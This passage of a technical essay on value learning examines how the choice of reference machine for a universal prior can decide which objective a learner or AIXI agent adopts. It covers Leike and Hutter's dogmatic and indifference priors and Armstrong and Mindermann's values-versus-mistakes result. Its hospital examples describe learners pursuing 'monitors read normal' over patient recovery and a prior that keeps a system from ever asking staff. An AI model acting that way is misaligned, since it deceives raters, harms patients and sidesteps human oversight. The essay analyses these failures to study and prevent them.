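6. What it does there can therefore depend on the reference machine, however much evidence it has.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is a special case of a known result in statistics. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) divides a model's unknowns into φ, which affects the data, and λ, which has no effect on the data once φ is fixed. Whatever the data, the distribution of λ given φ is then the same before and after observing them. In value learning, φ would be the group of equivalent objectives that contains the true one, and λ would be which objective in that group is the true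 one.

A universal prior covers so many objectives that it is easy to find pairs that predict the same ratings. Given any computable objective u, we can change its scores only for outcomes that no rater will ever judge. If ratings depend only on the scores of the outcomes being compared, the altered objective predicts the same ratings as u. It is also computable as long as a program can recognise the outcomes whose scores were changed. For example, if u is "patients recover", the altered objective could be "patients recover while anyone is still rating, and monitors read normal from then on".

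Pairs also arise without any such trick. Suppose raters see only a normal reading, and believe that 90% of patients with that reading are well and 10% are ill with a loose sensor. Their rating depends on 0.9 times the score for a well patient plus 0.1 times the score for an undetected ill one. Lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 9 leaves this sum unchanged. Repeating this change enough times makes undetected illness the best outcome without changing the probability of any rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) derives this kind of ambiguity for raters with a partial view, and works through a case in which every policy is optimal under some objective that fits the feedback.

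Raters' comparisons may not distinguish two objectives even when the raters see everything the robot does. Suppose one objective subtracts a point for every second a robot spends in a maze, another adds a point, and they score everything else alike. They differ by a constant two points per second, which cancels whenever raters compare clips of equal length. Yet the robot should generally head for the exit under the penalty, while the bonus may make it worth staying forever. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves more generally that such comparisons can fail to separate objectives that call for different behaviour. The proof applies to tasks that can end, under a standard model in which raters add up the rewards in each clip.

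Different machines can then lead to opposite conclusions from the same ratings. Suppose the hospital's raters only see cases in which monitors and health agree. Their ratings leave the prior odds unchanged, at a million to one for "monitors read normal" on U and 32,768 to one for "patients recover" on the V with code lengths of 125 and 110 bits. Two learners with these priors could make identical forecasts of every rating for decades. But if a sensor came loose and the screen showed a healthy pulse for a dying patient, only the learner using V would be likely to call a doctor.

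This is compatible with the theorem that universal priors converge in their predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) formulates that theorem for events in the observed sequence. "The next rating will favour the left-hand patient" is such an event, but "u is the right objective" is not if an equivalent v would have produced the same ratings. The usual statistical theorem that priors lose their influence does not apply either. One of its conditions, listed in *The Bayesian Way*, is that every parameter value some distance from the truth fits worse by at least a fixed amount per observation. That amount was 0.79 bits in the rating example, but it is zero between equivalent objectives.

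### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that, in tasks that never end, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which differ only in their units and starting point.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result in use. Most of the data sources the paper examines pass this test if the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the environment the learner learned in. In those cases, step 5 of the argument fails, and the reference machine's preference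 among rewards that would produce the same data is irrelevant.

The result changes when the learner moves to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the states it can reach there are very different, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference among hypotheses that fit the data. A learner with a universal prior prefers hypotheses with shorter code on the reference machine.

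The same paper also proves that a much smaller change can cause the same trouble. Suppose a treatment leads to recovery 90% of the time and to a complication 10% of the time. Many kinds of data reveal only an action's average score. If recovery scores 10 and a complication −10, the average is 8, but it is also 8 if recovery scores 0 and a complication 80. In a hospital where the same treatment causes complications 30% of the time, the averages become 4 and 24. Whenever the chances differ in this way, the data do not constrain the learned average in the new setting at all. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as they surely would in an objective about patients.

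Trained networks roughly illustrate how a bias can settle a choice that evidence leaves open, although their biases are not a universal prior. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on choices outside their training. The agents' preferences were coherent enough for fitted scores to predict the direction of about 90% of held-out comparisons, and shape tended to influence them more than colour. Earlier work had found that image-processing networks tend to favour shape, so the preference probably came at least partly from the kind of learner.

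Evidence can still indirectly shift the odds between objectives that it cannot distinguish. Suppose ratings show whether the hospital values comfort, but not whether it values health or only normal readings. Suppose also that the prior favours health over readings by 9 to 1 among objectives that include comfort, and readings over health by 9 to 1 among the rest. If comfort starts at even odds, so does health, and ratings showing that the hospital values comfort will raise the probability that it values health from 50% to 90%. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows more generally how such links in a prior can make data informative about something they do not identify.

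We arguably want this from a learner that must generalise from a small sample of someone's values, but the links between values come from the prior. If another reference machine had shorter programs for "comfort and normal readings" than for "comfort and health", the same ratings could have lowered the probability of health to 10%.

### Asking better questions

A learner that picks its own questions can ask about cases where the leading objectives disagree. If it asks directly about patients with loose sensors, who turn up in one of every thousand pairs, it needs 25 comparisons instead of 25,000. In the maze, comparing clips of different lengths would distinguish the penalty from the bonus.

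Amin and Singh show that a learner can work out how good each state is, to within a permitted error, if it may set up any environment and watch someone act optimally in it. The learner first offers choices between pairs of states, in a knockout tournament, until it has found the best state and the worst. It then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds by binary search until it knows how good the state is. One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With a thousand states and an error of 0.001, the learner needs about 30 experiments. The answer doesn't depend on a prior, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect it.

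Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to assume a learner can influence the environment so freely. A restricted learner can at best try everything available. In their simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the top reward was 10, the best single-maze method still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5 on average. They recommend choosing further mazes for the information each would reveal.

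Observing an agent in two environments may be enough to recover its reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for agents that trade some reward for more varied behaviour, and show that observing such an agent under two different discount rates can also work. The constant usually doesn't matter in a task without an end, but in a maze with an exit it can determine whether the agent should leave.

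Comparisons can do better still in theory. If raters make fewer mistakes the more two options differ in value, their error rate shows how much they prefer one to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited ratings of this kind, covering every possible fragment of behaviour, determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of the errors. The ratings also don't constrain the reward of anything that cannot happen in that environment, which matters if the learner later acts in one where it can.

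These results all assume a finite list of states, whereas a universal prior covers an unlimited number of outcomes. After any finite series of questions, some objectives still match the true one on everything asked but differ elsewhere. People can answer questions about imagined situations, which extends the evidence well beyond what they have seen. But they can only judge what they understand, so the reference machine still affects how the learner values situations that nobody could describe to it.

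### Hedging between the objectives that remain

A learner could take into account all the objectives that fit, and the Bayesian rule already does this by averaging their scores, weighted by probability. But if the odds are a million to one in favour of "monitors read normal", the benefit of calling a doctor for the patient with the loose sensor under "patients recover" must be more than a million times the harm under "monitors read normal" to raise the average. The average also needs a common scale. If the ratings only rank outcomes, they fit an objective and a thousand times that objective equally well, and the multiplied version counts a thousand times as much in the average at the same probability.

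If we ignore code length and spread belief evenly over the objectives that fit the evidence, what counts as even depends on the environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a two-state example to prove that a prior over the rewards that fit behaviour in one environment can be biased towards particular behaviour in another, even if the two environments differ only in their discount factor.

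Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use no prior. For each option, their method considers the reward, among those that fit the feedback, under which choosing that option would lose most. It then takes the option whose worst loss is smallest. They say most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. Because their method uses only the set of fitting rewards, its choice does not depend on which of them has the shortest program.

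This makes a learner sensibly cautious. Suppose it has ten possible actions, with scores from 0 to 1. If ratings have fixed the score of one familiar action at 0.5, choosing that action can lose at most 0.5, while choosing an unfamiliar one could lose as much as 1, so the learner chooses the familiar one. But if all ten are unfamiliar and any combination of scores fits the feedback, the learner can do no better than choose at random, with a worst-case expected loss of 0.9.

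Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that some problems have no robust solution, in which case the designer must gather more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. Unfamiliar situations will generally pose such problems when the class contains every computable objective. The designer could make the worst case less extreme by excluding objectives above a certain code length, but the reference machine determines which ones those are.

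### Relying on a sane machine

Many people would object that nobody would use the rigged machine V, and that any sane machine gives modest odds between sensible objectives. This is partly right. V has a special rule for u*, and a careful designer would presumably remove it, since V would be just as universal without it. Modest odds also make the other remedies work better. A bias of 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1, takes only about six informative comparisons to cancel, and an average over the objectives still gives weight to a severe loss under the less probable one.

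But ruling out blatantly rigged machines doesn't guarantee modest odds, because the bound between two ordinary languages allows differences of thousands of bits. The actual differences may be much smaller, but a designer would have to check them for the objectives that matter, including some that nobody has thought of.

Modest odds can also determine an action. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the monitors, and that examining the patient with the loose sensor gains 3 points under "patients recover" but loses 1 point under "monitors read normal", because it disturbs the equipment. The average score for examining the patient is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the learner leaves the patient alone. With odds of 4 to 1 the other way, the average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2, and the learner examines the patient. The two priors differ by only four bits, or about five comparisons' worth of evidence,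 but the learner will not get those comparisons if the ratings never include a patient with a loose sensor.

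## What a badly chosen universal prior does to an agent that acts

Unlike a learner that only watches, an agent that acts partly chooses its evidence, because it sees the results of only the actions it takes. A bad prior that a single easy test would refute can therefore last forever if it leads the agent to avoid that test. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner.

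### AIXI's prior over what earns reward

AIXI interacts with an unknown environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, where an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any series of actions. AIXI gives each environment ν a weight w(ν) from a universal prior, such as 2^−K(ν), and combines their predictions into a universal mixture,

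ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν.

It then picks the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest value under ξ. A policy's value is its expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

AIXI matters for value learning because its environments include the rewards. Two environments can contain the same hospital events and differ only in whether recovered patients or normal readings earn reward. AIXI's prior over environments is therefore also a prior over what earns reward.

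AIXI keeps part of the guarantee about prediction error, since its forecasts of the rewards from its own policy converge to the correct ones under any universal prior. But its forecasts about actions it never takes can stay wrong, and Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI's behavior.

### Adding an environment to a universal mixture

Their proof uses a short lemma. Let ξ be a universal mixture, ρ any environment in AIXI's class, and q and r positive fractions that sum to at most 1. Then

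ξ′ = qξ + rρ

is also a universal mixture. Every environment keeps at least q times its old weight, and a prior is universal as long as all the weights are positive. With q = 0.01 and r = 0.99, one handpicked environment gets at least 99% of the weight and the mixture still leaves nothing out. The machine rigged for a single objective used the same trick.

AIXI's class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The mixture ξ is one of these, so a designer can use it to build new environments.

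### The indifference prior

Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. We can build a new machine whose programs are the old machine's programs with m extra bits in front. At each step, the new machine XORs the agent's action with the next extra bit and passes the result to the program, so the program receives the other action whenever the bit is 1.

Coin flips supply the extra bits, so each action is equally likely to reach the program as a 0 or a 1. If an old program gave a reward of 1 for calling a doctor and 0 for waiting, half of its new versions reward calling and half reward waiting, so the expected reward is 1/2 either way. The agent can't work out the scrambling from earlier steps, because each step has its own bit. All policies therefore have the same value, and the agent's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

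This prior is fairly easy to dismiss because every program on the new machine is more than m bits long, and the construction works only for the lifetime it was built for.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior is more worrying, because it can make AIXI follow any computable policy π that a designer picks. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. For a small positive number ε, the new mixture is

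ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen a history h. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of ν by ν(h)/ξ′(h). Because ν and ξ give every such history the same probability, this factor is

ξ(h) / (½ξ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 2/(1 + ε),

whatever h contains. The posterior probability of ν is therefore 1/(1 + ε) at every step, and that of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure at the start that departing from π is ruinous, and it is exactly as sure after a million uneventful steps.

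If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it follows π, ν and ξ agree, and the value is whatever ξ predicts for π. AIXI therefore follows π as long as that value is above ε. With ε = 0.01, it follows a policy worth 0.02 even if ξ predicts 0.9 for another one.

No evidence can distinguish between observationally equivalent objectives. Here, a single departure from π could provide the evidence, since any reward above zero afterwards would refute ν, but the agent never departs. Giving it more data beforehand may not help either. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that the remedy for a poor choice of machine may be to train an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. That could correct many biases, but records of other agents safely departing from π are compatible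 with an environment that punishes only this agent.

### What AIXI can be made to do

Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic prior for π makes AIXI get a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays anything on average. Leike and Hutter note that other Bayesian reinforcement learners have the same weakness.

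More generally, for every computable policy π there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is as close as one likes to π's value in every environment. To prove this, the designer chooses a step after which the remaining rewards are negligible. Only finitely many histories are possible up to that step, so the designer can set ε below the value of π on all of them. "Do nothing" is a computable policy, so under some universal prior AIXI does nothing until the remaining rewards are negligible.

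The same results affect Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. But for any measure of this kind, AIXI can be given another universal prior that brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure so that AIXI scores badly. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can add an environment where that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

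Pareto optimality is not a reason to prefer AIXI over other policies, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever a rival does better somewhere, there is a computable environment that rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at a point where they differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine.

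### How little the machine has to change

One might hope to exclude such priors by requiring small compiler constants between the new machine and a trusted machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their two constructions, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds a third:

| Prior | Extra bits to run U's programs on the new machine | Extra bits to run the new machine's programs on U |
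|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U simulate itself. For the dogmatic prior, ε = 10^−2 takes 7 bits and ε = 10^−6 takes 20. The 100 bits that Hutter considers reasonable would allow an ε of about 10^−30. In the other direction, the number of bits depends on the length of π's description, and the least desirable policies, such as "do nothing", can have very short descriptions. A limit on compiler constants would therefore exclude the dogmatic prior only if it were much stricter than usual, and someone would still have to choose U.

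The Gödel prior affects AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that uses a program only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates its own value. The prior's reference machine first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and would produce an impossible value if it found one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search always fails, and the machine computes exactly what the original machine U does. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds the proofs it needs and never acts.

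This happens when only the description of the machine changes and the prior stays the same. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and describes a simpler approximation that converges to AIXI, so the Gödel prior is arguably more of a problem for AIXItl than for universal priors.

### A value learner that never asks

A similar construction seems to work for a value learner whose objectives score whole histories. The example below is modelled on Leike and Hutter's proof but is not a published theorem.

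Suppose the hospital system can ask the staff what to do about patients with loose sensors. For each objective u, with scores from 0 to 1, define a twin that matches u on histories in which the system never asks and gives 0 to all others. The twin is computable if u is. Start with any universal prior over objectives and move 99% of each objective's weight to its twin. Every objective still has positive weight, and the change adds about 7 bits of code length.

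Suppose also that whatever the system can learn without asking, for example by watching nurses, is equally probable under an objective and its twin. Then watching won't change the 99%. If the expected score under the original prior is 0.6 without asking and 0.9 with an answer, then under the new prior it is still 0.6 without asking but only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 with an answer, so the system doesn't ask.

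If someone made the system ask one question, the twins would assign 0 to everything that could happen afterwards, so they would no longer affect its choices. A designer could therefore defeat this prior by making the first question compulsory. But other twins could penalise the tenth question, or acting on an answer. A designer who did not know what the prior penalised would not know what to make compulsory. A milder version of such a prior might not look odd, because interrupting a nurse can harm a patient.

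### Ordinary priors also stop exploring

The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of a problem that also arises with priors not designed to cause it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and spreads the rest over all the steps at which the reward could start, with more on the early ones. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

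At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for not trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe reward of 1/2 forever and won't find out if the uncertain action starts giving reward at step 200.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally in every computable environment, even on average over time. A better reference machine can change which environments AIXI fails in, but it can't make AIXI succeed in all of them.

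### Making the agent explore

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. BayesExp, an algorithm surveyed in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), does this in bursts. Whenever the agent expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time, it ignores reward for a while and does whatever it expects to be most informative. The average gap between its value and the best possible value then shrinks to zero on any reference machine, provided the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow too fast.

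The agent can also use Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if that environment were the true one for a whole planning horizon, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, roughly one draw in a hundred is an environment without the special penalty, so the agent will eventually depart from π and discover its mistake. The reference machine therefore stops mattering in the limit, but with a 20-bit dogmatic prior the agent would need about a million draws to discover its mistake, which could be much too late in a hospital.

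Exploration can also be wasteful. In an example adapted from Leike, one slot machine is known to pay 0.999, one of a thousand others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines, on average, to gain 0.001 per step. AIXI would keep using the first machine if it discounted later rewards enough.

The agent in Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) instead acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence hasn't yet contradicted. If there are finitely many hypotheses, all deterministic, each contradiction removes at least one, so from some step onwards the agent does as well as it can from its current situation. Prior weights play no part in this, so a dogmatic prior would have no effect. However, the guarantee covers only finite or compact classes of environments, not the class of all computable ones. Someone would have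 to choose the class, and choosing the environments with the shortest programs would make the agent depend on the reference machine again.

### Why exploring can be dangerous

An agent must keep trying everything to be sure of eventually acting optimally in every computable environment. If it gives up on a course of action, some computable environment matches the true one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. If an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues use this need to keep exploring to prove that, with probability 1, an agent with this guarantee of eventual optimality will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction, which they count as incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal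 rewards forever.

The guarantee of asymptotic optimality gives the agent no reason to be careful, because once an agent is in a trap where every action is equally bad, whatever it does is optimal. Leike, using a formulation suggested by Toby Ord, writes that the agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

Such decisions always depend partly on the prior. If one door leads to a reward of 1 forever and another to 0 forever, and nothing shows which is which, an agent that finds out by trying a door finds out too late to switch. An agent may have no safe way to tell whether an untested action could really be ruinous or only seems so because its prior is dogmatic. Avoiding the action is sensible in the first case but a serious mistake in the second. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high.

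One proposed agent, Mentee, explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. A similar design might suit a value learner, because expected learning would determine when it asks, so a low expected score for asking would not be enough to stop it. But the mentor must be trustworthy, and Mentee is only guaranteed to match the mentor, not to find the best policy. In a simple test environment with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing agents that explore for themselves.

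### Where the result does not apply

Leike and Hutter prove that bad universal priors exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to choose one by accident. They call the reference machines that define these priors unnatural, though they mention two exceptions.

An agent that predicts a sequence and cares only about its next reward can abandon a dogmatic policy. Suppose the policy gets every third bit right. The agent learns when the policy is about to be wrong, and following it at those steps earns nothing. Only later rewards could make the agent follow the policy anyway, and it doesn't care about them. But a short horizon doesn't help if the policy earns a little reward at every step, because the dogmatic environment takes that reward away as soon as the agent deviates.

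The other exception is an agent in an ergodic environment, where it can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Leike explains that for AIXI to qualify, all of its hypotheses must be ergodic, not just its actual environment. They must also have finitely many states, and AIXI's planning horizon must grow without limit. No hypothesis can then include a permanent hell, and a sufficiently patient agent can tolerate any temporary one. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent stuck in a bad policy. A hospital system could hardly use only ergodic hypotheses, because it would have to assume that patients can't die.

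## Whether simplicity can separate a person's values from their mistakes

A learner that watches people can't infer their values directly from their behaviour, because people make mistakes. A nurse who leaves a dying patient alone may want the patient to recover but have misjudged the situation, or may not care. Behaviour depends on both the person's objective, R, and their planner, p, which includes their biases and errors, but the learner observes only the behaviour.

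In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that the shortest explanation of someone's behaviour would not attribute the right objective to them. They prove that in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are almost as short as the shortest one, and they conjecture that the right explanation is much longer.

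### Five explanations of one nurse

A planner p takes an objective R and returns a policy, so the nurse's policy is π = p(R). A pair (p, R) is compatible with the nurse if it yields exactly this policy. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the nurse would do in situations that never arise.

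Suppose the nurse can call a doctor or wait. The nurse calls when the alarm sounds and waits whenever the monitor reads normal, even if a sensor has come loose and the patient is dying. Most people would say that the nurse wants patients to recover but trusts the monitor too much. In this intended pair, R is 1 if the nurse calls a doctor for an ill patient or waits when the patient is well, and 0 otherwise, while p picks the action that would be best if the monitor were right.

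Four other pairs yield the same policy. The last three columns show what a competent learner would do if it adopted each objective:

| Pair | Objective | Planner | Alarm, patient ill | Normal reading, patient well | Normal reading, patient ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Patients recover | Trusts the monitor | Call | Wait | Call |
| (p_π, 0) | Everything scores 0 | Follows π under any objective | Either | Either | Either |
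| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for following π, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest score | Call | Wait | Wait |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for following π, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest score | Wait | Call | Call |
| (−p, −R) | The reverse of R | Trusts the monitor and picks the lowest score | Wait | Call | Wait |

The second, third and fourth rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, whose planners are indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy, respectively. They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs in the last row cancel and the nurse still follows π.

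The indifferent planner is compatible with every objective, so the policy alone rules out none. Watching the nurse in more environments doesn't help, because the learner already has the nurse's full policy, and all five pairs predict it. It did help in Amin and Singh's setting, where the person was known to act optimally.

The possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the learner adopts, there is an objective under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be derived from what is.

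### Reasonable languages

A simplicity prior is the usual way to choose among hypotheses that fit equally well. Here it would give each compatible pair a weight of about 2^−K(p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this could work in a language designed to favor the intended pair. Because there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, they instead define a reasonable language by which operations it can carry out with short programs.

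They start from six basic operations:

- attach the zero objective to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to an objective
- run a planner on an objective to get a policy
- put a minus sign in front of both members of a pair
- turn a policy into the indifferent planner that always returns it
- turn a policy into the objective of following it

Each can be written as a short program in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for instance, needs a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one so far.

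Combining these operations gives four conversions, F₁ to F₄. The first three turn any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and F₄ turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). F₁, for example, runs the planner on the objective to get π, builds the indifferent planner for π and attaches the zero objective. The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any conversion can add to the code length of any pair:

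max [K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)].

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c.

For the proof, let the shortest compatible pair have m bits. F₁ turns it into (p_π, 0), which therefore has at most m + c bits. No compatible pair has fewer than m bits, so (p_π, 0) is within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs. F₄ converts the intended pair into its negation and back, so their code lengths differ by at most c bits.

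Every reference machine is c-reasonable for some c, because one can put a program for the conversion in front of the program for the pair, as in the proof of the invariance theorem. If one language has an F-complexity of 20, any other language has an F-complexity of at most 20 plus the two compiler constants between them. The theorem therefore covers every machine, but it is informative only when c is small. The claim that c is small in ordinary languages is an informal judgment, though a convincing one. A designer could guarantee a small c with the method that Bauwens and colleagues use to encode chosen transformations in few bits. Giving each conversion its own three-bit prefix would bring the F-complexity down to 3.

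### What a few bits can decide

Pairs within c bits of each other needn't have similar probabilities. If c = 10, the theorem allows the intended pair to be anywhere from 1/1,024 as probable as its negation to 1,024 times as probable.

A learner that averages over objectives may need only a slight advantage. Suppose it gives probability w to R and the rest to −R. Its average objective is

wR − (1 − w)R = (2w − 1)R.

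The learner ranks actions exactly as R does if w is above one half, and in reverse if w is below one half. Adding the zero objective doesn't change the ranking, because it contributes nothing to the average. If these were the only candidates, a single bit in favour of R or −R would determine whether the learner behaved well or disastrously.

The machine could easily supply that bit by accident. Much engineering software is written to minimise a function rather than maximise one. In a language with a built-in minimiser and a library of harms, a program that assigns high numbers to suffering and a planner that seeks low numbers could well be shorter than the intended pair. A learner that took high numbers to be good would then adopt the opposite of the nurse's objective.

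The indifferent planner p_π causes a different problem. If the code lengths of planners and objectives add, the pair (p_π, R′) has a weight of about 2^−K(p_π) × 2^−K(R′) for any objective R′. The first factor is the same for every R′, so among these pairs the odds between objectives are still the prior odds. On the machine U, those odds favour "monitors read normal" over "patients recover" by a million to one, whatever the nurse does.

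Sezener's prior over human values has the same weakness. Some of the agent programs it counts ignore the reward. Others reverse the reward's sign before acting on it, so a reward program and its negation get similar weights. The importance of this weakness depends on whether the intended pair of reward and agent programs is among the shortest.

### Whether the intended pair is much longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, in a reasonable language, the intended pair is not close to the shortest compatible pair. If it were 1,000 bits longer than the shortest, its weight would be 2^−1000 times as large, and a slight advantage over its own negation wouldn't help.

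Their main reason is that the intended pair has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner must include this bias, which psychologists call anchoring, and also specify how strong it is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair implies how far almost every decision falls short of the best one. For the degenerate pairs this shortfall is trivial, since it is always zero for the first two and the same at every step for the third.

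They also argue that what counts as a mistake depends partly on who is judging. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division into values and mistakes therefore contains information about the judge that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division, without success.

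A critic can accept everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove and still reject the conjecture. Every degenerate pair contains π, so a program for it must produce π. If the shortest way to do so is to run the intended planner on the intended objective, then the degenerate pairs only add to that program, and the intended pair is the shortest. The detail of human biases shows that the intended pair is long, but it doesn't rule this out, because human behaviour is also very complicated and the conjecture depends on the difference in their complexity. The intended pair also contains more information than the behaviour, but so does any way of generating the behaviour, so this doesn't support the conjecture either.

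The best reply is that the intended pair determines both the person's policy and a long list of their shortfalls. A program that outputs both must be longer than one that outputs only the policy, unless a short program can compute people's biases from their behaviour. The conjecture is therefore false only if such a short program exists. Nobody has found one, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

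A better reason to believe the conjecture is that people probably don't contain a planner and an objective as separate parts. The shortest program for someone's behaviour might describe a brain, its history and its surroundings, without any component that one could extract as "what this person wants". People would then have to decide which parts of the description a learner should respect and which it should correct.

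### The comparison with physics

The argument might also seem to prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by a starting state and a set of laws, and that explanation has degenerate rivals too. One has an empty starting state and a single law that lists everything that happens. Another puts the whole history into the starting state and has laws that do nothing. Both can use the shortest program for the history, so they are almost as short as any explanation could be. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

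One answer is that the division matters less when the aim is prediction, since all five pairs predict the nurse perfectly. According to the online essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, we attribute preferences to people to find out what they want and satisfy it, rather than to predict them better. But physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and the law that lists the actual history gives the wrong answer to every such question.

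A stronger answer is that physicists have much better evidence about their laws than we have about a person's planner. A law turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, so a single history tests it on many inputs, and experimenters can set up new ones. A planner turns a whole objective into a whole policy, but each person provides only one policy, and nobody observes the objective that produced it. We could pay the nurse to pursue another goal, but we would need to know how the payment changed the nurse's objective, which is the kind of thing we want to learn.

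Double negation is also possible in physics. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on all electric charges, and rewriting the laws to match, changes no prediction. The swap is harmless because nobody has to act on the sign. But the sign matters to a value learner, because it adopts the objective it infers, and pursuing R and pursuing −R require opposite actions.

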